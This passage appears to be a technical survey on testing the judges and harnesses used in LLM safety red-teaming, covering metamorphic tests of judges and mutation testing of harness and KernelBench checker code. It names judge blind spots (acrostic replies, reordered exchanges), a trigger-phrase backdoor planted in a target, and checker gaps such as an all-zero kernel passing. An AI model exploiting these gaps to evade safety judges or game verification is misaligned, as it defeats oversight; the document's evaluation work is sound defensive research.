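GPT-3.5 graded 203 of the 1,000 joined texts 1 or 2, which counts as safe, while GPT-4o gave only 2 of them a safe grade. The test needs no human labels because a safe grade on a joined text always means the judge made a mistake. If the text is actually safe, all four earlier unsafe verdicts were wrong, and if it is unsafe, the new verdict is wrong. But the 203 failures are not independent, because each exchange occurs in about 80 groups, so as few as three unusual exchanges could have caused all of them.

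GPT-4o did much worse on mixtures of safe and unsafe exchanges. The team joined 16 exchanges at a time and changed only their order. GPT-4o labelled about 80% of the texts safe when the safest exchanges came first, about 40% when the order was random, and 1% when the least safe came first. The grading instructions describe a single exchange, so the correct grade for a mixture is unclear. But the exchanges are unrelated, so their order should not affect the grade.

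### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that generates such edits for any language-model judge. The research organisation RAND released the tool in March 2026. It tests judges and does not run safety evaluations itself, despite the word "harness" in its name.

Most of the tool's edits should leave the verdict unchanged. These edits alter blank lines, spaces and indentation, paraphrase the reply, or lengthen or shorten it while keeping the facts. Another edit rewrites the reply so that the correct label changes, which should reverse the verdict. The tool also submits unaltered copies to check whether the judge gives consistent answers.

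The RAND team tried the tool on four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) using four benchmarks. HarmBench and FORTRESS test whether models help with harmful requests, AgentHarm gives agents harmful multi-step tasks, and PERSUADE consists of school essays graded from 1 to 6. To limit the cost, the team used only 16 items from AgentHarm and 10 from each of the others.

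For AgentHarm, language models edited the transcripts of an agent's work so that they broke the grading rubric, and the judges had to notice. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the expected verdict on 68.75% of these transcripts, and the other three judges on 87.5%. (Opus replaced Sonnet in this test because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score.)

With 16 transcripts, these percentages correspond to 11 and 14 correct verdicts. The lowest p-value McNemar's test could give for Opus against a judge with 14 correct verdicts is 0.25, which occurs if the two differed on only three transcripts. A score of 11 out of 16 is compatible with a long-run rate from about 41% to 89%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that Opus is the worse judge. When the edits instead brought the transcripts into line with the rubric, Opus tied for the best score, with 15 out of 16, and Gemini had the lowest,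 with 12.

The team also reports average scores over the four judges for each edit:

| Edit | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered copies) | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (range of three tests) | 50.0% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Reversed label | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally disturb judges more than wording changes do, with FORTRESS as an exception. The evidence is weak. The scores are mainly the share of items that received the expected verdict, so a judge that mislabels the original reply will probably fail the layout test too. On HarmBench, the judges scored only 68.2% on unedited replies, so layout changes can explain only part of the failures. Some HarmBench scores, such as 53.3% and 93.3%, are also impossible with 10 items, though they would fit 15.

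The 50.0% for reversed labels on FORTRESS could indicate a serious fault, since a judge that misses a change from harmless to harmful is of little use. It could also mean that the edits were too weak. On AgentHarm, people had to correct 14 of the 16 rule-breaking transcripts, mainly because GPT-4o's safety guardrails interfered with writing them. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, made the FORTRESS edits, though the human reviewers accepted those without changes.

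### Separate relations for each judge

A fixed list of edits does not suit every criterion, so in SANE (October 2026), Ludwick and Hsiao had an AI agent design the tests for each judge. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5, reads the judge's criterion and code, along with some sample inputs. It works out which abilities the criterion requires and writes recipes, each with an edit and its expected effect on the score. It then applies each recipe to sample texts.

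Every test must then pass the three validity checks described earlier, which cover the recipe, the new text and the expected effect. Ludwick and Hsiao checked 10 tests per usable recipe. If at least 6 passed, they counted the recipe and its valid tests as a validated test family.

A comparison of SANE with RAND's tool covered judges of faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Both tools used the same model to write tests, without human review.

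| Result | SANE | RAND's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct recipes that fit a criterion | 108 | 7 |
| Validated test families | 77 | 21 |
| Families with at least one violation | 31 | 10 |
| Rank correlation with human-labelled performance | 0.852 | 0.100 |

The gap between SANE's 108 and RAND's 7 overstates SANE's advantage, because RAND's tool reuses its seven recipes for every judge, which gave 25 usable combinations of recipe and judge. SANE has 77 validated families, 3.7 times the 21 from RAND's tool, but this lead depends on the threshold. If all 10 tests must be valid, SANE has 22 families, 8 of which contain a violation, and RAND's tool has 14, 7 of which contain a violation. SANE did find violations in all five judges, while RAND's tool found none in the judges for professionalism and toxicity.

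The rank correlation indicates whether the tests separate good judges from bad ones. Ludwick and Hsiao had 11 language models judge faithfulness and ranked them twice, first by the share of tests they passed and then by how well they distinguished faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a dataset with human labels. The two rankings largely matched for SANE but were almost unrelated for RAND's tool.

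This is the best evidence that SANE's tests measure something real, since the FaithBench labels played no part in writing them. But SANE's ranking used 165 tests and the other ranking only 55, so part of the gap may come from noise. The comparison also covers only faithfulness, not toxicity, which is the closest of the five criteria to red teaming.

With no human review, the validity of the tests depends on majority votes over three GPT-5.2 runs. Repeated voting gives limited protection because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), language models voted on which of two answers was better, and going from one vote to five raised one small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

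Validation errors could also inflate the number of faults, because a family counts as finding a fault after a single violation. Suppose a faultless judge has a 5% chance of failing each approved test, because the test is bad or the score varies randomly. With eight tests in a family, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. SANE counted faults in 31 of 77 families, or 40%. The 5% is hypothetical, so this does not show that the 31 findings are false, but a human would have to check the violations to determine how many are real.

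Using a language model to validate tests can also hide faults in judges. If GPT-5.2 overlooks a change in a text, it will reject the test because the edit seems not to have been made. The suite then loses a test that might have shown that a judge overlooks the same kind of change.

### Newer judges

The style and joining experiments tested judges from 2024 or earlier. Later studies found similar problems in newer judges, but they used different tests, so they don't show how far the earlier faults persist.

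Yang and colleagues asked judge models which of two answers was better, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. The swap changed 32.0% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a small judge, and 14.7% of those of MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate one. These were general comparisons rather than safety verdicts.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on a Chinese benchmark. All seven missed most of the harmful replies written as acrostics, where the first characters of the lines spell out a message. Most judges caught more of the harmful replies to prompts that told the target model to play a role. However, one of them, PolyGuard, labeled almost every reply to three such prompts unsafe, including more than 98% of the harmless ones.

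A judge can also fail to respond when the definition of harm changes. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges new background information or a different definition of safety. The judges could use new information, but they seldom changed a verdict when the information or definition conflicted with the standard of safety they already applied. This failure is directional, meaning that the verdict should change but doesn't, so edits that preserve the correct verdict cannot reveal it.

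Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, show that a judge can pass an invariance test and still be of little use. They gave judges pairs of identical answers, for which the right verdict is a tie, and pairs in which one answer was better. With strict instructions, one version of Qwen2.5 called a tie on all 102 identical pairs but picked the better answer in only 58.8% of the others. With neutral instructions, it again made no mistakes on the identical pairs and picked the better answer in 82.4% of the others.

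Another way to test a judge is to replace it and keep the replies fixed. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand physical risks, used GPT-5 as its judge. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini-3.7-Flash changed no model's score by more than 1.5 points. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical answers, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed on only 67% of 3,534 replies (kappa = 0.19). GPT-5.4-nano labelled 1,147 replies unsafe that Sonnet labelled safe, and the reverse happened 15 times.

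Newer judges can therefore still disagree widely. The difference may arise because *EmbodiSafety* gives its judges reference answers and separate criteria for each part of a reply, which leaves less room for interpretation. The medical study suggests that its two judges applied different thresholds or read the instructions differently. The gap between their unsafe rates also depended on the target model. It was 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash but less than 5 for Grok 4.3, so the choice of judge strongly affects how these two models compare.

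### Changing the task or subject of a benchmark

In May 2026, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, changed the input to four safety benchmarks and ran five older models on them, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. In one experiment, they told the models to summarise each input instead of responding to it. The results moved in opposite directions:

| Benchmark | Measure | GPT-3.5, before and after | Mistral-7B, before and after |
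|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotAnswer | Requests refused | 92.0% and 37.5% | 74.9% and 41.0% |
| ToxiGen (hateful inputs) | Toxic replies | 1.5% and 29.0% | 1.4% and 34.3% |
| HarmBench | Attack success rate | 39.0% and 25.0% | 89.0% and 13.0% |

The models look less safe on DoNotAnswer and ToxiGen but safer on HarmBench. All of these scores could be correct. On DoNotAnswer, the refusal rate falls because a summary of a harmful request is not a refusal. On ToxiGen, a faithful summary of a hateful sentence may repeat the hate. On HarmBench, a summary of a request for malware contains no malware, so HarmBench's judge should not count it as a successful attack.

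The scores therefore need not stay the same when the task changes, and this violation does not prove a fault in the judges or the target models. It is evidence against treating any one of these benchmarks as a general measure of safety, because the same change moves their scores in opposite directions.

In another experiment, GPT-4o adapted the inputs to finance, social media, sports and chemical engineering while trying to preserve their harmful intent. Mistral's ASR on HarmBench fell from 89.0% to 15.2% in the finance version. Gugg and colleagues suggest that classifiers often overlook harm in specialised vocabulary. But the models wrote new replies to the adapted requests, so Mistral may also have refused more often, or GPT-4o may have made the requests milder. Claude 3 Haiku gave the adapted requests average ratings between 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5, but it did not rate the replies.

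Checking the judge on the new replies helps show whether a change in the score comes from the target model or the judge. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) sent five models the same harmful prompts in different forms, including English, Chinese and a mixture of languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies. GPT-4o then rescored 250 of them and agreed with Claude on 95.2% about whether they gave harmful help. A person also labelled 185 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge is equally accurate for every form of the prompt, any remaining change in the score must come from the target model.

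Gugg and colleagues also ran the classifiers from all four benchmarks on every reply. Most pairs of classifiers agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa below 0.20. One classifier looks for refusals, two for toxic language and one for compliance with a harmful request, so polite instructions for making a bomb should get different labels from them. The low agreement therefore doesn't mean that most of the labels are wrong.

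### Rewritten security challenges

Researchers can check whether two programs are equivalent more reliably than whether two sentences mean the same thing, because they can run the programs. In *Capture the Flags* (February 2026), Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, including researchers at Imperial College London and UK AISI, used this advantage with security challenges. In these challenges, an AI agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to find a secret text called the flag. Evaluators use them to measure how well models can hack.

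The team took 16 challenges from two public benchmarks and rewrote each one in 23 ways. They renamed variables and functions, inserted code that never runs or has no effect, added misleading comments, and combined these changes. They ran an existing solution on each new version and confirmed that the same method still found the flag. They then ran nine models in 13 configurations, five times on each version.

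| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed | 97.3% |
| One kind of insertion | 88.5% to 97.0% |
| All four kinds of insertion | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with all four kinds of insertion | 55.7% |

The models therefore did not depend on recognising familiar names. The combined changes had a large effect, but rarely by causing wrong answers. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures occurred when the agent reached its 200,000-token limit, and 1.1% after three wrong flags. With all four kinds of insertion, the agents made about twice as many tool calls as on the originals, often to search for the relevant lines.

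The harness only compares the submitted flag with the correct one, so the drop is not a judge's error. It is also only weak evidence against the target models. The existing solution proves that a challenge is still solvable, but the challenge may now take more work, and extra work can push a run past the token limit, which counts as a failure. An evaluator who saw only the 55.7% might underestimate what a model could do with a higher limit. Repeating the failed runs with a higher limit would show by how much, but the team did not do so because of the cost.

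The experiment did show that three challenges in one of the benchmarks can no longer distinguish between current models. Almost every model solved them in all versions, because the agent only had to run a program that was already there.

### False alarms

Cho and colleagues conducted the largest check of how many violations are real. They ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, covering four ordinary language tasks, such as answering questions and detecting opinions. Of these tests, 18% found a violation. In the sample they checked by hand, about 60% of the violations were real faults (62% in the detailed results).

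Multiplying 18% by 62% suggests that about 11% of all tests found a real fault. This estimate is rough because the sample gave equal weight to every combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how many violations each had produced. Violation rates ranged from almost 0% to 80% across relations.

The most common cause of false alarms was a bad edit. In one test, an edit was supposed to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?" without changing the question's meaning, but it turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. For example, the comparison program sometimes failed to recognise that "unknown" and a similar reply meant the same thing. This did not happen in the task with three fixed labels, where answers could be compared exactly.

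A safety judge that answers yes or no resembles the task with fixed labels, so most false alarms in tests of such judges should come from the edits. The 62% does not carry over directly, since it comes from other tasks and from edits of varying quality. The share of real faults is probably much higher in the style experiment, where a person relabelled the rewritten replies. For SANE, that share depends on how often GPT-5.2 approved a bad test. Joining exchanges or changing their order carries less risk of false alarms, because it leaves the wording intact.

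Repeating a failed test does not reliably separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad edits. Rerunning a test shows whether a violation is random, but it leaves a bad edit in place, so someone has to inspect the edit to tell whether the model should have given the same answer.

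Metamorphic tests also miss many errors. The datasets contained correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could check the model's answer to each original input. That answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, but the relation also failed in only about 10% of the tests, so roughly three out of four wrong answers passed. The model probably often made the same mistake on both inputs. In about another 11% of the tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, which can reveal faults that the labelled data alone would miss.

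These rates may differ for current models. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, March 2026), which describes their testing tool, still reports results for the same three models. A better model might produce fewer real violations, but bad edits would remain, so the share of false alarms could rise.

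## How mutation testing works, and mutants for a red-teaming harness

A harness can pass every metamorphic test and still contain faults that none of those tests could reveal. Mutation testing estimates how much a set of tests would miss by counting how many planted faults the tests detect. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) is an early account of the idea.

### Killed, surviving and equivalent mutants

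The tester starts with a program that passes all its tests, makes a mutant, which is a copy with one small change, and reruns the tests on it. If any test fails, the mutant is killed, and if all of them pass, it survives. The tester repeats this with many changes, typically replacing an operator or a constant, altering a condition, or deleting a statement.

*Lecture 2* of a software engineering course illustrates this with a function min(a, b) that should return the smaller of two numbers. It returns a if a < b and b otherwise. The table shows what three mutants return for two inputs. The right answer is 1 in both cases.

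| Change | min(2, 1) | min(1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| a < b becomes a > b | 2 (killed) | 2 (killed) |
| Delete the comparison and always return b | 1 (survives) | 2 (killed) |
| a < b becomes a ≤ b | 1 (survives) | 1 (survives) |

No input can kill the last mutant. It differs from the original only when a and b are equal, and then it doesn't matter which one the function returns. Such a mutant is equivalent to the original program, so it should not count against the tests. With M mutants, of which E are equivalent and k are killed, the mutation score is

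$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{k}{M - E}$$

A tester who checks only min(2, 1) kills one of the two countable mutants and scores 50%. Adding min(1, 2) raises the score to 100%. If the equivalent mutant stayed in the denominator, the score could not exceed 67%, and the tester might waste time looking for a test to kill it when none can exist.

Errors in E can distort the score in either direction. Suppose 100 mutants include 20 equivalent ones and the tests kill 72. The correct score is 72/80, or 90%. Leaving the equivalent mutants in the denominator gives 72/100, or 72%. But if the tester gives up on the 8 other survivors and labels them equivalent too, the score becomes 72/72, or 100%, even though the tests still have 8 gaps.

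No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so one option is to count a mutant only after finding an input that exposes it. Du, Luu and colleagues call such an input a kill witness in *Measuring the Checker* (2026). They mutated programs for graphics processors and obtained 8,253 mutants that were not obvious duplicates or equivalents, of which 7,384 had a witness. The official tests killed 6,136, which is 83.1% of the mutants with a witness but only 74.3% of the 8,253. Counting only mutants with a witness leaves out any real fault for which nobody has found one yet. In this experiment, a later search with inputs written by a language model produced witnesses for 431 mutants that had survived every earlier input.

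Equivalence also depends on which outputs the tests examine. Suppose a harness stops calling the target model once an attempt succeeds, and a mutant continues to the last attempt. The attack success rate (ASR) is the same, so a test that checks only the ASR cannot kill this mutant, but a test that counts the calls can.

The original program has to pass every test before it is mutated, because a test that always fails would kill every mutant and produce a perfect score. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) reports that one tool built to measure a checker's tests returned a score of 100% while measuring nothing.

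However, the original program can pass its tests and still be incorrect. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects and had a language model write tests from the faulty code (*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*). Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault. If a harness has a test of the first kind, a mutant that happens to repair the fault fails that test and counts as killed, which raises the mutation score.

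### Do mutants resemble real faults?

Mutation testing rests on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so real faults are small. The coupling effect is that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones.

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they checked whether the test that exposed it also killed mutants that the other tests had missed. It did for 73% of the bugs. Another 10% would need stronger or new kinds of mutant. For the remaining 17%, no obvious kind of mutant exists, mostly because fixing the bug meant changing the algorithm.

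The connection was often weak. When the bug-exposing test ran no additional lines of code, it killed only two more mutants on average, and 40% of such tests killed no additional ones.

A larger study at Google, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), gave a similar result. The team took 1,502 high-priority bugs and looked for mutants that the existing tests missed but the tests added with the fix caught. They found at least one for 1,043 bugs, or about 70%. If the developers had seen such a mutant earlier, they might have written a test that caught the bug. The team also inspected 50 of the other bugs and found no suitable kind of mutant for 23. They conclude that mutation testing helps check whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm.

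The same limit applies to a harness. The keyword rule that gave the translation attack an ASR of 96.0% worked as designed, so it would still pass tests that kill every one of its mutants. Standard mutants can also miss the bug from the start of this report, in which the attack stores its text in one variable and the inference code reads another. Common tools do not swap variable names because doing so can easily quadruple the number of mutants. However, Petrović and colleagues found that such mix-ups caused a notable share of the bugs that had no matching mutant, so a harness tester should write these mutants by hand.

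Language models can also write mutants. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared mutants written by language models with rule-based ones on 851 real Java bugs. The rate at which tests that expose the bugs also detect the mutants was 76% for the language models' mutants and 44% for the rule-based ones. But the language models' mutants had a compilation failure rate 33 percentage points higher, and more of them were duplicate or equivalent.

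Researchers disagree about how well the mutation score predicts the detection of real bugs. A larger set of tests tends to kill more mutants and catch more bugs because it is larger. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found correlations mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when the number of tests varied, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 when it was fixed. The top-scoring tenth of test sets still caught more bugs than random sets of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, it averaged 11 percentage points for Java programs and 46 for C programs.

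*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that the low correlations are largely a statistical artefact. For one bug, 42% of the available tests could expose it, so nearly every random test set did. Because detection hardly varied between sets, the correlation was 0.00. For a bug that only one test could expose, fixing the test set size raised the correlation from 0.39 to between 0.57 and 0.70.

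In their own simulation, choosing tests to run more of the code worked at least as well as choosing them to kill mutants, until the tests ran all the code they could reach. After that, choosing tests to kill mutants worked better. For a harness, this suggests first checking that the tests run every line, including the error handling, and then using mutants to check whether the tests would detect faults in those lines.

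The coupling effect may be weaker for code written by language models. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 faults in such code, keeping only the hardest one for each programming task. Test sets that killed as many mutants as possible triggered wrong behaviour for 32.2% of the faults, but reported only 1% to 2% of them. This was because language models had also written the expected results, often by following the faulty code. Selecting hard faults makes these figures pessimistic, but they still show that triggering a fault is of little use if the test expects the wrong answer.

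Together, the studies support using surviving mutants to find missing tests, but they do not show that a mutation score of 90% means a 90% chance of catching the next real bug.

### Six mutants of the 200-request harness

Suppose the harness from the earlier examples allows K = 3 attempts per request. If the judge crashes, the harness should stop with an error and print no ASR. If it cannot read any reply to a request, the request should stay in the total as a non-success.

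The tests use stub models and a stand-in judge, which labels a text harmful if it contains an agreed nonsense word. A stub "complies" by including that word, so nobody has to write anything dangerous. Every stub reply is a single line. For the tests with shuffled requests and a larger K, the stub complies on every attempt for 30 requests and refuses the other 170.

The table gives the ASR that each version of the harness prints. Two figures are the results before and after the change.

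| Version | Shuffled order (must stay the same) | Stub always refuses (must be 0%) | Stub always complies (must be 100%) | K raised from 3 to 5 (must not fall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 15%, 15% | 0% | 100% | 15%, 15% |
| Attack step skipped | 15%, 15% | 0% | 100% | 15%, 15% |
| Reply cut at the first newline | 15%, 15% | 0% | 100% | 15%, 15% |
| Judge crash counted as safe | 15%, 15% | 0% | 100% | 15%, 15% |
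| Verdict inverted | 85%, 85% | 100% (killed) | 0% (killed) | 85%, 85% |
| Unreadable replies dropped from the total | 15%, 15% | 0% | 100% | 15%, 15% |
| Only the first of K replies judged | 15%, 15% | 0% | 100% | 15%, 15% |

The tests kill one of the six mutants, a mutation score of 17%. The other five print the same figures as the original harness. Even the mutant that inverts the verdict passes two of the four tests, because an ASR of 85% is as stable as one of 15%.

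Wang and colleagues distinguish three reasons a mutant can survive, and all three occur here. The tests may never run the changed code, as with code that handles judge crashes or unreadable replies, since neither occurs in these tests. The changed code may run but have no effect, as when the harness looks for a newline in a one-line reply. Or the fault may have an effect that no test checks. For example, skipping the attack changes every prompt, but these stubs give the same reply to every prompt.

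Each reason requires a different kind of test: one that triggers the error, one with a more varied reply, or one whose result depends on the step in question. The following five tests kill the surviving mutants.

| Added test | Original harness | Surviving mutant | Mutant's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stub complies only if the prompt contains the attack text | 100% | Attack step skipped | 0% |
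| The stub complies, but only after a harmless first line | 100% | Reply cut at the first newline | 0% |
| The stand-in judge crashes on one reply | Error, no ASR | Judge crash counted as safe | An ASR, no error |
| The stub complies with 30 requests, refuses 120 and sends unreadable replies to 50 | 15% | Unreadable replies dropped from the total | 20% |
| The stub refuses twice and complies on the third attempt | 100% | Only the first of K replies judged | 0% |

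The stub that reacts to the attack should check for the complete attack text. If it checked for a single word, a harness that sent only half of an optimised suffix could still pass. The same stub should give 0% with the attack switched off, and this check also catches a harness that applies the attack in its baseline runs.

The nine tests now kill all six mutants, but a score of 100% covers only the faults someone thought to plant. A seventh mutant could skip the last request and divide by 199. When the stub always complies, this mutant prints 199/199, which is still 100%. Every test that expects 0% or 100% misses it in the same way. The test with unreadable replies catches it only if it compares unrounded figures, since 30/199 is 15.1% and the correct figure is 15%.

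Shuffling, which killed none of the original six, can kill this one. If the last request was refused and a shuffle puts one of the 30 successes in its place, the ASR changes from 30/199 to 29/199. This happens in 15% of shuffles, so 19 shuffles give a 95% chance of seeing the change. A test that kills nothing in a small set of mutants may still be worth keeping.

### Using mutants to improve metamorphic relations

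Metamorphic relations can serve as the tests in mutation testing. A relation kills a mutant if it holds for the original harness and fails for the mutant, so the tester does not need to know the correct ASR. Xie and colleagues measured their relations for machine learning programs this way.

The nine relations listed earlier for the 200-request harness kill three of the six mutants. Switching on the attack should change the prompts that the stub receives, but it doesn't in the mutant that skips the attack. Adding a blank line at the start of a harmful reply should not change its label, but it does in the mutant that cuts the reply at the first newline. Replacing a refusal with a harmful answer should change the label from harmless to harmful, but the mutant that inverts the verdict changes it from harmful to harmless.

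The three survivors show where relations are missing or too weak:

- **Judge crash counted as safe.** None of the relations makes the judge fail. A new one can require that a run which normally finishes stops with an error when the judge crashes on one reply.
- **Unreadable replies dropped from the total.** Making all the replies to one refused request unreadable should leave the ASR at 30/200. The mutant changes it to 30/199.
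- **Only the first reply judged.** The existing relation requires only that the ASR not fall when K rises, and the mutant's ASR never changes. Suppose that for 10 requests the third reply is the first harmful one. Raising K from 2 to 3 must then raise the ASR by exactly 5 points.

The tester can repeat the cycle of writing relations, running them on mutants and using the survivors to decide what to add. Language models may help find harder mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a method that gives a model a correct program and its tests and asks for a faulty version that passes those tests. A larger, hidden set of tests then confirms that the version is faulty.

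### Mutating the code, the replies or the target model

The mutants described so far are faulty copies of the harness code. A tester can also alter the target model or the replies that the judge grades, but those experiments test different things.

| What the tester changes | What should detect the change | What a survivor means | When the mutant should not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | The harness's tests | A test is missing or too weak | The change can never affect the results |
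| A reply | The judge | The judge overlooks this kind of change | The edit did not change the correct label |
| The target model | The whole evaluation, including the attack | The evaluation cannot find this weakness | The planted weakness does not work |

For example, a tester could replace the false accusations in a letter with praise. If the judge still labels the letter harmful, the mutant survives. This is also a directional metamorphic relation, and the label-reversing edits in RAND's Judge Reliability Harness work the same way. Someone has to check that the edit changes the correct label, just as code testers have to look for equivalent mutants.

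To mutate the target model, a developer could train it to comply whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and then see whether the attack finds the weakness. The stub that complies only when it sees the attack text is a very simple version of such a target. With the stub, the attack must succeed, so a low ASR proves that the harness is faulty. With a trained weakness, a low ASR could mean that the attack never tried the right phrase, that the harness lost the reply or that the judge mislabelled it. Testing the code and the judge separately first makes the result easier to interpret.

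A high score for one kind of mutant is weak evidence that the tests catch other kinds. The tests could kill every mutant of the harness code while the judge still misses harmful answers written as stories.

### Cost and random results

Every mutant needs its own round of tests, which takes a lot of computation for large programs. At Google, where developers' changes trigger 500 million tests a day, Petrović and colleagues describe a system that mutates only changed lines that the tests already run. It makes at most one mutant per line and shows developers no more than seven per file. One per line is usually enough, because in more than 90% of the lines for which the team made several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none.

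Mutation testing also takes up developers' time, because many surviving mutants do not lead to a useful test. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), Google used feedback from more than 20,000 developers to filter out unhelpful mutants, such as changes to logging, and the share of useful mutants rose from 15% to 89%. Mutants that change logging may be worth keeping in a safety harness, where the log can be the only record that distinguishes a refusal from a failed call.

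A harness is small by comparison, and most of the cost comes from calling the target model. Running nine tests on six mutants takes at least 54 runs. With 200 requests per run and three attempts at each, that is about 32,000 calls to a live model. Replacing the model with a stub makes these calls almost free. Du and colleagues reduced compile time by changing how they compiled their mutants, from about 200 seconds per mutant to 84 milliseconds. For all 10,303 mutants they generated, that cuts the total from 24 days to 14 minutes.

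Stubs also make it clear whether a mutant has been killed. With a live model and a true ASR of 20%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a tester who requires significance at the 5% level needs a gap of about 8 points to count a mutant as killed.

A mutant that lowers the ASR by 3 points would then be killed only about 12% of the time, while an equivalent mutant would be "killed" 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point fault, the tester would need about 14 runs each of the original harness and the mutant. Rerunning a surviving mutant until some test fails doesn't solve the problem, because an equivalent mutant will eventually fail too.

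The tester should also run the tests repeatedly on the original harness and remove any that sometimes fail. Just and colleagues removed inconsistent tests from their automatically generated sets until each set passed five times in a row. Five runs catch very unreliable tests but can miss less unreliable ones. A test that fails at random 10% of the time passes five times in a row with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, and would kill about one in ten mutants regardless of the planted fault.

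Du and colleagues had a related problem with numerical programs, because two correct programs can round differently and give slightly different results. They discarded every test input on which a correct program failed. For a harness with a language-model judge, the equivalent precaution is to have the judge label the same stored replies several times before introducing any mutants. A single changed label then probably means that a mutant has been killed, but only if the reply got the same label every time before.

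## Experiments that inject faults to measure checkers

In 2026 several researchers used mutation testing to measure checkers, the programs that decide whether a piece of work is acceptable. The checkers they tested grade circuit designs, class diagrams, evidence files, logical proofs and code for graphics processors. None is a red-teaming harness, but a harness also has to accept or reject things automatically, so the faults these checkers miss suggest where a harness needs tests.

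Researchers planted faults in the items a checker grades to see whether the checker would catch them. They also planted faults in the checker's own code to see whether its tests would catch those.

### Faults that the official tests miss

KernelBench is a benchmark in which AI models write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Its official check runs each submission and a reference program on five sets of random numbers and compares the outputs. If y is the reference's output and ŷ is the submission's, the submission passes when every output satisfies

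$$|\hat{y} - y| \le 0.01 + 0.01\,|y|$$

Some developers also use these verdicts as the reward when they train models to write kernels. If the check has a gap, a model can learn to write faulty code that passes.

In the September 2026 experiment mentioned in the previous section, Du and colleagues made 10,303 mutants of correct kernels, of which 7,384 were detectable, and this check missed 16.9% of those. The share varies widely with the kind of fault:

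| Kind of fault | Example | Detectable mutants | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus becomes minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two dimensions of a table swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Ties between equal values broken differently | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | The last few elements skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Parallel threads no longer wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
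| Precision | Results stored with fewer digits | 271 | 78.6% |

Random numbers exercise nearly all the arithmetic in a kernel, so a wrong sign usually changes the output. Boundary faults go undetected because the official inputs divide evenly into blocks, so the code for leftover elements never runs. The tolerance allows small errors, so precision faults are also missed.

The 78.6% miss rate for precision mutants depends heavily on the mutants that store results in a 16-bit format. These make up 183 of the 271 precision mutants, and the check missed 169 of them. It missed about half of the other 88. The overall miss rate of 16.9% also depends on the mix, because arithmetic mutants are by far the most numerous. If the six kinds of mutant had equal weight, the miss rate would be 28%.

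The tolerance can even let a kernel pass when it returns only zeros. One problem requires a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With 393,216 numbers, the average share is about 0.0000025, roughly 4,000 times smaller than the allowed error of 0.01, so the all-zero kernel passes every time. More random inputs would not help, because the shares would be just as small. A kernel can also omit a step that replaces negative inputs with zero and still give the right answer, because the official inputs all lie between 0 and 1.

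Faults were also harder to detect in some longer programs. Du and colleagues tested complete neural networks and found that about 90% of VGG-19's mutants survived the official check, but only 11% of ResNet-18's did. They attribute the difference to long chains of similar steps, in which later steps can mask an early error. These percentages include mutants that nobody has shown to be detectable, so they may overstate the check's weakness.

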